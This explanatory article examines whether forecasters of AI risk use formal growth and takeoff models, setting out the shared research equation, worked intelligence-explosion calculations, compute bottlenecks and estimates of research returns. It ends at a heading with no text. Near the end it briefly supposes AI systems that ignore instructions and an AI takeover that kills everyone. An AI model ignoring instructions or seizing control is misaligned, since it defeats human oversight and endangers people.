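# Do forecasters and experts use formal growth and takeoff models when they judge AI risk?

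## What would it mean to use a formal model when judging AI risk?

A forecast of AI risk is the estimated probability that artificial intelligence will cause a disaster of a stated size by a stated date. Researchers gather these forecasts in surveys and forecasting tournaments, and the answers can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Separately, economists and AI researchers have built formal models of how automation could speed up economic growth and AI progress. A formal model is a set of equations or a simulation that turns stated inputs into a forecast by fixed rules. Few studies have directly examined whether the people who give the probabilities use these models.

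### The probabilities and the people who give them

Studies differ in what they count as a disaster. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It asked separately about human extinction and about catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed the institute's research director about both measures in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Other researchers ask about existential catastrophe, which includes both extinction and a permanent collapse of civilisation. Estimates also depend on which causes they cover. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that the tournament's experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, while for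 extinction caused by AI, AI experts gave 3% and superforecasters gave 0.38%.

Superforecasters are people with a record of very accurate forecasts. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) recruited a group of them for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Most had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest had done very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Superforecasters' records come mostly from questions that resolve within about two years, whereas forecasts of AI risk span decades. The other regular source of probabilities is domain experts, who work professionally on the subject of the forecast: AI researchers in companies and universities, policy researchers in think tanks, and economists. The XPT brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months.

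Karger argues for collecting these numbers because people who debate AI policy already assume some level of risk without stating it. Published probabilities give them a common starting point, much as long-running surveys of expected inflation do for economists. Karger also concedes that nobody yet knows how to elicit forecasts properly for events this unlikely. Waiting won't settle much either. The AI experts put the chance that humanity survives to 2100 at about 97%, and the superforecasters put it at 99.6%, so survival would barely favour either side, a difficulty raised in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The reasoning behind a forecast is therefore one of the few things an outsider can examine. Most studies collect it as a rationale, the written explanation a forecaster gives alongside a probability.

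### Three ways to reach a number

An AI catastrophe would involve many separate events, so how people arrive at a probability is easier to see on a smaller question, such as whether world output will grow by 15% in a single year at some point this century. In the XPT's version of this question, inflation-adjusted global GDP had to exceed 115% of the highest figure for any earlier year, which excludes a mere rebound from a slump. Such growth would be explosive, meaning far above anything in the historical record, though authors set different thresholds. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, sets it at more than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider a roughly tenfold acceleration in growth.

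The simplest method starts from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. This works reasonably well for natural plagues. Astral Codex Ten infers from centuries of records that the chance is about 25% per century, or 20% between now and 2100. A forecaster can then lower that estimate because medicine has improved. For 15% growth, there are no past cases to count. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, according to Davidson's shorter *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), and a forecaster who starts from that record will give 15% growth a low probability.

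A base rate for economic growth is less neutral than it looks, because it depends heavily on the forecaster's judgement about how far back to look. Over the past 150 years, income per person in the richest countries has grown steadily at about 2% a year. Over the past 10,000 years, growth in world output has sped up. Davidson notes in his longer study that growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Naively extending that pattern gives 30% annual growth within a few decades. Davidson puts some weight on both records, and on the data alone he would neither expect explosive growth by 2100 nor rule it out.

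A forecaster can also split the question into steps and multiply their probabilities. For explosive growth, the steps might be that someone builds AI able to do most human work, and that this AI then greatly speeds up the economy. The second step needs a conditional forecast, which is a probability that assumes some other event happens. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu assign roughly 50% odds to explosive growth by 2100 if AI that can broadly substitute for human labour arrives. For the first step, Davidson's post for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, gives two estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2100: about 80%, from a colleague, Ajeya Cotra, and about 20%, from Davidson's own comparison with earlier technologies. Multiplying each by 50% gives 40% and 10%. The gap between these results comes entirely from the first step, though the calculation is only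 an illustration because the two sources define both the AI and the growth a little differently. Davidson's overall estimate of the chance of AI-driven explosive growth this century was at least 10%.

A growth model is a formal model of how labour, capital and ideas produce economic output over time. As Davidson explains, the model combines inputs such as machines, workers and the current level of technology into output, and the economy reinvests part of that output in more machines. In the standard versions, reinvestment alone cannot sustain growth, because each extra machine adds less once every worker already has plenty to operate. Long-run growth then has to come from technology and population, whose paths the modeller sets outside the model, often using United Nations projections. If machines can replace workers, this limit weakens. The economy can invest more output in AI systems, which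 produce more ideas and more output, and in many models growth accelerates. A takeoff model is a formal model that applies similar reasoning to how fast AI capabilities rise once AI does part of the AI research.

To get a probability out of any such model, the user gives each uncertain input a range, has a computer draw values from the ranges many times, and calculates the share of runs in which the event occurs by a given date. The result depends on the ranges the user chooses and the rules the model's builder chose. Erdil and Besiroglu find the case for explosive growth plausible after weighing nine counterarguments, but they say high confidence in it is unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how strict regulation will be or how scarce land, energy and capital will be.

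### A worked example

In May 2023 Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, released the Direct Approach model, an interactive tool that estimates when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI here means AI with effects on the scale of explosive growth. Very roughly, the model estimates how much computing power it would take to train such a system, and when developers will be able to afford it as their budgets grow and their algorithms improve. It is a formal model that bears on the 15% question, though it is not a growth or takeoff model in the strict sense.

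For *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to run Epoch's Direct Approach model on the tournament's forecasts. XPT participants had predicted how much the largest AI training runs would cost and how quickly algorithms would improve, so the researchers could replace some of Epoch's inputs with these forecasts and keep the rest. They could then compare the result with the probability of transformative AI by 2070 that participants gave directly in a follow-up survey. The survey defined transformative AI as growth of more than 15% in a year.

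| | Epoch's default inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Yearly improvement in algorithms (orders of magnitude) | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Model output: median year of arrival | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
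| Model output: probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2070 that the group stated directly | not applicable | 3.75% | 16% |

(An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 0.2 a year means that algorithms become about 1.6 times as efficient each year.)

The superforecasters' inputs were far more cautious than Epoch's, yet the model still returned a probability of 53%, about fourteen times as high as the one they stated. Hadshar rightly warns against reading the 53% as their real opinion, since most of the other inputs remained Epoch's. The model also dates AI by computing power, whereas the survey question concerned measured output, and a forecaster may well believe that very capable AI could exist for years before GDP shows it. The comparison does show that the superforecasters' stated view did not follow from this model plus their own expectations about spending and algorithms.

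The tournament's forecasters could hardly have used Epoch's tool, because the tournament closed in October 2022, seven months before the tool's release. Epoch presents the default output as an extrapolation of past trends, not as its staff's considered view, so even the people who build a model may not forecast with it.

### Four degrees of use

"Using a model" can mean several things, and it helps to separate them.

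A forecaster uses a model most fully by running it with their own inputs, such as how fast spending will grow or how much work machines can take over, and letting the output shape their final number. Someone who then adjusts the output, for example from 53% under the Direct Approach to 40% because regulation might slow things down, has still used the model. In Hadshar's exercise, the researchers ran the model afterwards, so the exercise is evidence about the forecasters' beliefs but not an example of forecasters using a model.

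A forecaster may instead cite a number from someone else's model as evidence, either an output or an assumption built into it. Cotra's earlier model of AI timelines, for example, estimates the computing power that transformative AI would need by comparison with biology. When XPT teams forecast the cost of the largest AI experiment, one team explained that its higher estimates "follow Cotra in predicting pretty fast scaling", up to limits set by company budgets and the historical cost of megaprojects. The team adopted her expectations about spending, which are among the inputs to her model, rather than her date for transformative AI, and could have done so without opening her spreadsheet.

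A still weaker use of a model is to borrow its argument. Borrowing differs from citing in that the forecast uses none of the model's numbers. Another XPT team, answering the same question, attributed one member's enormous spending forecast to the possibility of "an AI-driven economic explosion" that would free almost unlimited resources for AI. This is recognisably the feedback loop in the growth models, but the passage Hadshar quotes gives no growth rate, equation or source. The forecaster might have met the idea in an economics paper or in a blog post.

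Finally, a forecaster may not use a model at all, even if the rationale is full of arithmetic. One XPT team was asked how much more efficiently computers would learn to classify images by 2030. It took the past improvement, 44-fold in seven years, and projected a further 8.7-fold improvement over four years, or 222-fold over ten, at the same rate. Although a fitted trend is a kind of fixed rule, this calculation only extends a base rate. It isn't a growth or takeoff model because it doesn't represent why efficiency improves or what might change the pace.

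All of these rationales are about spending and efficiency, not catastrophe. They illustrate the categories but are weak evidence of how common each one is among people who forecast AI risk.

### Why use is hard to observe

Rationales are the main evidence of how forecasters reached their numbers, but they are poor evidence. They are short, and many of the surviving XPT texts are summaries that a team wrote for all its members. A phrase such as "most team members seem to have extrapolated" doesn't show what each person did. The XPT's organisers also rewarded forecasters for rationales that improved other people's accuracy, and Karger and colleagues offered $500 prizes to experts and superforecasters for the best ones. A forecaster who wants a prize will probably write down the argument most likely to impress a reader, which may not be the one that produced the number.

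Rationales that don't mention a formal model are especially hard to interpret. An economist who has taught growth theory for twenty years may think in its terms but write only that AI will raise productivity and that firms will adopt it slowly. A superforecaster may have read a takeoff model and found it unconvincing, but write only a sentence about historical trends. A researcher who searches either rationale for a model will find none, even though the economist relied on one and the superforecaster considered one and rejected it.

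The way researchers sort rationales can widen this gap. Karger and colleagues used a language model, with manual checks, to identify the "drivers" respondents mentioned when forecasting economic growth, such as slow adoption, an ageing population or AI-enabled research breakthroughs. Superforecasters were the only group whose leading driver was historical growth trends. These drivers are good evidence of what people considered but much weaker evidence of their method, because a driver like "research breakthroughs" could come from a growth model, a newspaper or the forecaster's own experience in a laboratory. The older tournaments that identified the superforecasters help even less. According to Karger, they did not look at the quality of explanations, so they left a long record of who was accurate but very little about how those people reasoned.

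A forecaster has used a formal model if a different output from the model would have changed their probability. A citation alone doesn't establish this, because someone who already believes that AI will transform the economy can easily find a model that agrees and cite it. Readers also can't tell from a rationale written once, after the forecaster had settled on a number, whether the model affected that number.

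Researchers can at least ask forecasters how they work. The European Central Bank surveys professional forecasters every quarter about inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area, and every five years it also asks about their methods. In the 2018 round, 53 institutions replied (ECB, 2019). Only around 10% said that judgement played no role in their point forecasts, meaning their single best guesses. About 20% of forecasts for up to a year ahead were based essentially on judgement, compared with about 50% of those for four to five years ahead. About three quarters of respondents relied essentially on judgement for their probability distributions, which assign probabilities to a range of possible outcomes.

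These institutions have working models, abundant data and new results to check their forecasts against every few months, yet they still combine model output with judgement, and they rely on judgement more at longer horizons. Forecasts of AI risk are probabilities and look decades ahead, so judgement probably matters at least as much in them. However, the ECB's respondents were describing forecasts of ordinary economic quantities no more than five years ahead, so their percentages can't simply be applied to forecasts of catastrophe.

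## How do the models get from automation to explosive growth or a fast takeoff?

Most growth and takeoff models use the same equation for how research turns into progress. Their forecasts differ widely because modellers disagree about how much research AI can do, what else research needs, and whether to include a feedback loop.

### The equation both families share

Let A stand for the level of technology. In a growth model, A is the productivity of the whole economy. In a takeoff model, it is the quality of AI software, usually meaning how much useful work the software gets out of a given amount of computing power. Let S stand for research effort. Then:

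growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The economist Charles Jones published an equation of this form in 1995, and Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, call it the Jones model.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29% unless research effort rises to compensate. In AI, for example, developers got an easy gain they can't repeat by removing duplicated text from their training data (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability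 in the Intelligence Explosion*).

While people do the research, S depends on population and budgets rather than on A. The growth rate of A then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of S, where rising effort just offsets rising difficulty. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If r is 2 and the number of researchers grows by 2% a year, technology improves by about 4% a year and doesn't accelerate.

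Automation makes S depend on A. Better AI provides more or better AI researchers, who in turn produce better AI. If S rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth now speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, that is, if r exceeds 1. Growth stays constant if r is 1, and progress continues but slows if r is below 1.

Forethought, a research organisation, illustrates the threshold with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI system writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same hardware can now run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two systems need three months for the first six and four systems need four and a half months for the next 18, so progress slows. If the second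 doubling takes only three papers, two systems finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Progress keeps speeding up as long as each doubling takes fewer than twice as many papers as the last.

### A worked example with fixed computing power

The simplest case to calculate is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates through better software alone. Suppose AI does all AI research and the stock of chips never grows. If a software improvement halves the computing power each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so S is proportional to A. If the first doubling takes six months, Forethought's rough estimate of the pace of software progress in early 2025, each later doubling takes 2^(−(λ−β)) times as long as the one before.

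The results for β = 0.5 are:

| λ | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 71% | 8 days | 20 months | 20 months |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 93% | 3 months | 45 months | 90 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 6 months | 60 months | never |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 107% | 11 months | 84 months | never |

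With λ = 1, the first five doublings take 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 and 1.5 months. Each takes 0.707 times as long as the last, so even infinitely many doublings would take only 6 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 20 months. With λ = 0.6, the total is about 90 months. With λ = 0.4, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, but software still improves about a thousandfold in seven years, which most people would call fast.

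A forecaster can't get a date from r alone. It determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 0.2 and β were 0.1, r would be 2, as in the top row of the table, but infinitely many doublings would take 90 months rather than 20.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the same calculation with values estimated from the history of three AI fields. It averages Ho and Whitfill's estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and starts from a doubling time of four and a half months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, AI progresses more than ten times as fast as at the start, covering what is now a year's progress in about five weeks.

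These examples start from roughly today's pace, but automation could raise the pace before any feedback begins. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that AI as good as a human expert would need no more computing power to run than current systems, which may well be wrong at first. Forethought's rough guess is that this much extra labour might cut the doubling time to a month or two. If it started at one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress slowed markedly, even with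 an r of 0.7.

No real process can fit infinitely many doublings into 20 months, so the equation must stop working by then. It allows infinitely many because it sets no minimum time or amount of computation for a piece of research. But experiments take time to run, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and chips work at a finite speed. Any given job must also require some minimum amount of computing power. As software approaches that minimum, more research yields less improvement, so r falls below 1 and eventually reaches zero.

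The equation might stop working much earlier. Economists tested it on inputs and outputs that grew by a few per cent a year, but an AI workforce could grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. Ho and Whitfill warn that the equation would implausibly predict almost instant progress from a large enough workforce. They point to an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current level of software limits how much extra effort can achieve at any moment. This version is more realistic but harder to estimate from data.

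### How bottlenecks limit the effect of automation

The worked example assumes that AI can do every part of the research. Real production and research combine many inputs, and automation may make only some of them plentiful. The result then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of 0, production needs its inputs in fixed proportions, just as each taxi needs one driver. Above 1, a plentiful input can make up for a scarce one without limit.

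Growth modellers usually choose a value between these. Take an elasticity of 0.5, and suppose that machine work (M) and human work (H) matter equally. Output is then:

output = 2 ÷ (1/M + 1/H)

If M and H both start at 1, output is 1. If machine work rises tenfold, output rises to only about 1.8. If machine work, which is half of the economy's inputs, becomes unlimited, 1/M falls to zero and output only doubles, because human work now limits it.

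In this version, people stay in their old jobs, but in Tadepalli's model of research tasks, people whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining tasks. If AI can do unlimited amounts of half the tasks, twice as many people work on each of the others, and output quadruples. Output is still capped, but at a higher level.

The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. When the two inputs matter equally and people stay on the same tasks, unlimited machine work multiplies output by 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, by about 3 at 0.61, and by about 30 at 0.83. At 1 or more there is no ceiling. The argument also applies within AI research, where the scarce input may be computing power for experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines an elasticity of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress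 only about 30-fold. That would rule out an endless explosion but still fit 30 years of progress into one year.

The limit that this kind of bottleneck puts on output rises as AI takes over more tasks. In Tadepalli's version with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI work on 90% of tasks multiplies output by 100, and unlimited AI work on 99% multiplies it by 10,000. Bottlenecks are therefore a strong argument against an explosion driven by partial automation, but a much weaker one if automation keeps spreading quickly.

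### A forecast without a feedback loop

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, is one of the best-known forecasts of AI's economic effects. It uses Hulten's theorem rather than the shared equation or a feedback loop. The theorem implies that a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total productivity by that part's share of the economy times the cost saving in that part.

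*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) sets out the inputs to Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity. About 20% of tasks in the US economy are exposed to AI, and companies could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves an average of 27% of labour costs on these tasks. Labour is only part of the total cost, and Acemoglu's result implies a share of about 57%. Multiplying 4.6%, 27% and 57% gives a productivity gain of about 0.71% over ten years, or roughly 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowers the ten-year total to less than 0.53%, because early studies of AI at work covered tasks that are easy to learn.

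The result depends heavily on the inputs. In 2024 the economists Aghion and Bunel used the same kind of formula but read the evidence differently, and reached a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times as much. But no plausible inputs would produce explosive growth. If companies used AI for every task in the economy and saved the same 27% of labour costs, the formula would give about 15% over the decade, or less than 1.5% a year. The calculation leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of research and any reinvestment of output in more AI workers.

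That omission is reasonable in a ten-year forecast for AI like 2024's. But it makes the calculation weak evidence about a future in which AI can do most jobs, because Hulten's theorem applies to small changes.

### Growth models in which machines replace workers

Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth starts with production rather than research. If AI can do workers' jobs, adding machines no longer requires more people to operate them. Doubling both the machines and the AI workers then doubles output, and any improvement in technology raises it further.

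Suppose machines and AI workers produce goods each year worth half of what they cost to build, and the economy reinvests half of those goods in building more of them. Their stock then grows by 25% a year before wear and tear, even with no new ideas. In a review of growth models with near-total automation, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, whereas automating research would speed up the change but might not produce it alone.

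Korinek and Suh built a model in 2024 that turns this argument into growth rates. As Cunningham describes it, the model ranks tasks by how much computation they require, and AI takes over more of them as computing power grows. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so the tasks people still do act as a bottleneck. The outcome depends chiefly on whether the difficulty of human work has an upper limit. If it does, AI eventually performs every task. Otherwise, people always have something left to do and no takeoff occurs.

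When full automation takes 20 years, growth in Korinek and Suh's simulations rises to about 18% a year, while wages fall by about 85%. When it takes five years, output eventually doubles every four years, which is growth of about 19% a year. The speed of automation in the model therefore affects the timing of fast growth much more than the eventual growth rate. An 18% growth rate would meet the 15% threshold in the XPT's question but not the 30% threshold in Davidson's study.

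Epoch AI, which also built the Direct Approach tool, released a larger model called GATE in 2025. In GATE, investment buys computing power for AI, more computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. World output grows 30% a year by 2035 with the model's default inputs. Growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, so bottlenecks are present but not severe.

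In GATE, a hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest to maximise people's welfare over time, and the best choice for 2025 was about $25 trillion. No group of companies or governments invests on that scale, and assuming such a planner probably makes growth arrive sooner in the model than it would in practice. Epoch designed GATE for qualitative insights rather than precise predictions.

A newer model, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), combines production and research. It has two feedback loops, one in which progress in each field of research helps the others and one in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so software research doesn't have to reach the threshold alone. In a simulation they call simple, AI does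 all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The infinity has the same problem as in the software example, so the result is more useful as a sign that modest automation outside AI companies could matter a great deal.

### Takeoff models

Early models of AI progress focused on how much computing power advanced AI would need. Cotra's 2020 model estimated this from several "biological anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up and the much larger amount that evolution used to produce brains. Cotra then projected when a developer could afford that much computation, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and larger budgets. The median date was around 2050. The model doesn't include AI speeding up its own development.

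In 2023 Davidson added that loop in what became known as the compute-centric model. In the model, as AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up software and hardware research, and companies invest more. The main inputs were the computing power needed to train AI that could do all cognitive tasks, and how much less was needed for AI that could do 20% of them. Davidson's median estimate of the time it would take to get from 20% to 100% was about three years. Both models predate AI agents that carry out research tasks for hours or days, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

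Forethought's 2025 work focused on r. It considered what happens once AI can do all AI research, so its analysis didn't depend on how much computing power such AI would need. Forethought's best guess was that r lay between about 1 and 4 under historical conditions, when researchers had more computing power every year, and between about 0.5 and 2 with computing power held fixed. It concluded that an explosion was at least decently likely, but that nobody could be confident either way.

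The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, also models the path to full automation. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), updated at the end of that year, has three stages. AI first automates coding, then develops research taste (the ability to choose good research directions), and finally drives an intelligence explosion. The update put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous models. Much of the change came from the group expecting AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding, an effect nobody could measure well at the time.

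METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, counted 33 parameters in that model and published a version with eight. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a median date of late 2032 for AI to do more than 99% of AI research and development. This forecast does not depend on full automation of coding or superhuman research taste, which drive the AI Futures Project's faster timelines, in which superintelligence arrives by about mid-2031. The simpler model is easier to check, but its results are imprecise. In most simulations, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035.

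Most takeoff models use a single number for the quality of AI. Tadepalli argues that this makes an explosion look easier than it is, because it implies that enough copies of a mediocre researcher could replace an outstanding one. Tadepalli's model instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold research back, while improving only capability spreads the same computing power over more tasks. An explosion therefore requires returns on both measures to exceed 1.

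To measure capability, Tadepalli uses METR's data on the longest tasks that AI can complete half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Combined with data on how long different tasks take, this implies that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The estimated returns to capability are 3.45, well above the threshold, but the returns to efficiency are only 1.07.

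Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges based on published evidence, and 49% of them produced an explosion. The return to efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli says that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the chosen ranges and the model omits computing power for experiments. The figure is even further from being an estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

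### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the number of times software efficiency has doubled by the number of times research effort has doubled over the same period. In Tadepalli's calculation, the number of staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings, while efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives an r of 1.07.

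Ho and Whitfill instead use the number of papers published in a field as a stand-in for research effort. Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates also includes one that Davidson and Houlden based on computer vision data.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought (2025), computing power growing | Several fields, plus judgement | none given | 1 to 4 |
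| Forethought (2025), computing power fixed | The same, adjusted downwards | none given | 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Efficiency at fixed tasks, company staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

All the central values are above 1, but of the estimates that give a range, only Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1. The estimates also aren't independent, because several use the same kinds of data on past efficiency gains.

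A more serious problem is that computing power was growing quickly while these gains were made, so researchers could run more and larger experiments each year. A calculation that counts only papers or staff attributes all the progress to people. Ho and Whitfill tried to correct for this with OpenAI data on both staff and computing power, and their figures imply an r slightly less than 1. They also considered what would happen if computing power stopped growing. If it contributes about two thirds of research effort, every estimate of r falls to a third of its value. Even the 1.89 for language models becomes 0.63, which is too low for an explosion.

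That correction depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, which Ho and Whitfill set at 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from data on AI companies and got opposite answers from two reasonable versions of their model. In the baseline version, the two inputs are strong substitutes, so AI researchers could make up for a lack of chips. The other version accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments and gives an elasticity close to zero, so more AI researchers would achieve little without more chips.

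Other errors may make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates cover only the efficiency of a model's main training run and ignore later improvements, such as better fine-tuning or tools. They also miss new abilities that don't show up as lower computing costs. Forethought suggested that each of these omissions might plausibly double r. Overall, the evidence makes a software explosion quite plausible, but the data aren't enough to determine whether r would exceed 1 once computing power stopped growing.

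### Which inputs researchers measure and which they guess

The best-measured inputs describe AI companies' recent past: how many people they employ, how much they spend on computing power, how long a task their systems can complete, and what it costs to run a model at a given level of performance. Companies have also begun to report how much of their research AI does. According to Anthropic's figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, the share of the company's research and development work that AI did with only broad human oversight rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. Anthropic publishes only totals, so modellers can't see which tasks remain.

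Researchers also measure efficiency, but their results differ widely. Tadepalli combines four estimates. Prices of openly available models imply that AI needs about 3.2 times less computing power each year to reach the same score on a science test. Studies of the computing power needed for training give a factor of about 2.7 for language models and 2.5 for image recognition. The fourth estimate comes from retraining older types of model with and without particular innovations. Most of the gains appeared only at large scale, and the rest amounted to about 9% a year.

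The choice between these figures can determine whether an explosion occurs in the model. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, the highest estimate gives an r of about 1.4 and the lowest gives about 0.1. In the simulations, an explosion occurred in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

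Much of the rest is closer to guesswork. Modellers usually set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, taking these values from studies of how ordinary companies substitute machines for workers. Nobody has measured the elasticity for AI that can do most cognitive work. Acemoglu's inputs have a similar weakness. His estimate that companies would automate 23% of exposed tasks comes from a study of computer vision, but he applied it to AI in general.

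Modellers also have to decide how a gain in efficiency translates into research ability. Chan and colleagues assume that it raises the effective number of researchers proportionally, but they call this questionable for improvements that make AI more capable rather than cheaper. The equation may greatly overstate what a large number of weak researchers can contribute and greatly understate the effect of a small gain in ability. Historical data also can't show how far software can improve on fixed hardware before r falls below 1. Forethought sees no good reason to expect this limit to be just above human level, but the size of any explosion depends on where it is.

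## Do the models produce a probability of catastrophe?

Most growth and takeoff models don't produce a probability of catastrophe. They give a date, a speed or a growth rate, such as late 2032 for near-complete automation of AI research in METR's model, or 30% annual growth by 2035 in GATE. A forecaster who accepts one of these outputs still has to judge how likely a catastrophe is if the output is right. A few economic models include a risk of extinction, but their builders assume its size rather than calculate it.

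### The second judgement

For explosive growth, the two judgements fit together like this:

P(catastrophe) = P(growth) × P(catastrophe | growth) + P(no growth) × P(catastrophe | no growth)

The vertical bar means "given". A growth model can supply P(growth), and P(no growth) is 100% minus that. The two conditional forecasts have to come from somewhere else.

Suppose two forecasters study the same growth model, and both raise their probability of explosive growth from 20% to 40%. The numbers in this example are invented.

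| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe if growth is explosive | 15% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it isn't | 1% | 5% |
| Overall risk when the chance of explosive growth is 20% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| Overall risk when the chance of explosive growth is 40% | 6.6% | 3.4% |

Forecaster A's first total is 20% × 15% plus 80% × 1%, or 3.8%. The two forecasters start with almost the same total, but their totals differ more after both apply the same model. The change in overall risk equals the change in P(growth) multiplied by the difference between the two conditional forecasts. If a forecaster's conditional forecasts are equal, even a perfect growth model doesn't change the risk estimate.

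The "no growth" case includes any catastrophe in which an AI system kills everyone before companies have put it to work across the economy, because the system would never show up in GDP. A forecaster who expects a sudden takeover could reasonably assign most of the risk to the "no growth" case.

### Why fast growth might raise or lower the risk

One reason to expect more risk from a faster takeoff is that it leaves less time to test AI systems and respond to problems. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, AI progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months. At that pace, as much progress would happen during a three-month safety test as now happens in two and a half years. AI might speed up the testing too, but lawmaking and elections probably wouldn't speed up tenfold.

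Explosive growth would also be a sign that AI is very powerful. The economist Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation underlies many takeoff models, writes in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that explosive growth and extinction are correlated, because AI able to transform living standards is also the AI most likely to be dangerous. This matters to a forecaster even if growth doesn't cause the danger, as long as explosive growth is more common in worlds where AI is dangerous.

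But growth could equally be a sign that people can control AI. Companies are unlikely to hand most of their work to systems that often ignore instructions, and an economy can't grow by 30% a year for long if its institutions are collapsing. People in a richer society may also be willing to pay more for safety, because they have more to lose and need the extra income less. Forecasters disagree about whether growth raises or lowers the risk.

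All four arguments are plausible, but none includes a measured effect size. Their net effect could be positive or negative, and may depend on how fast growth is.

### How much risk would be worth taking?

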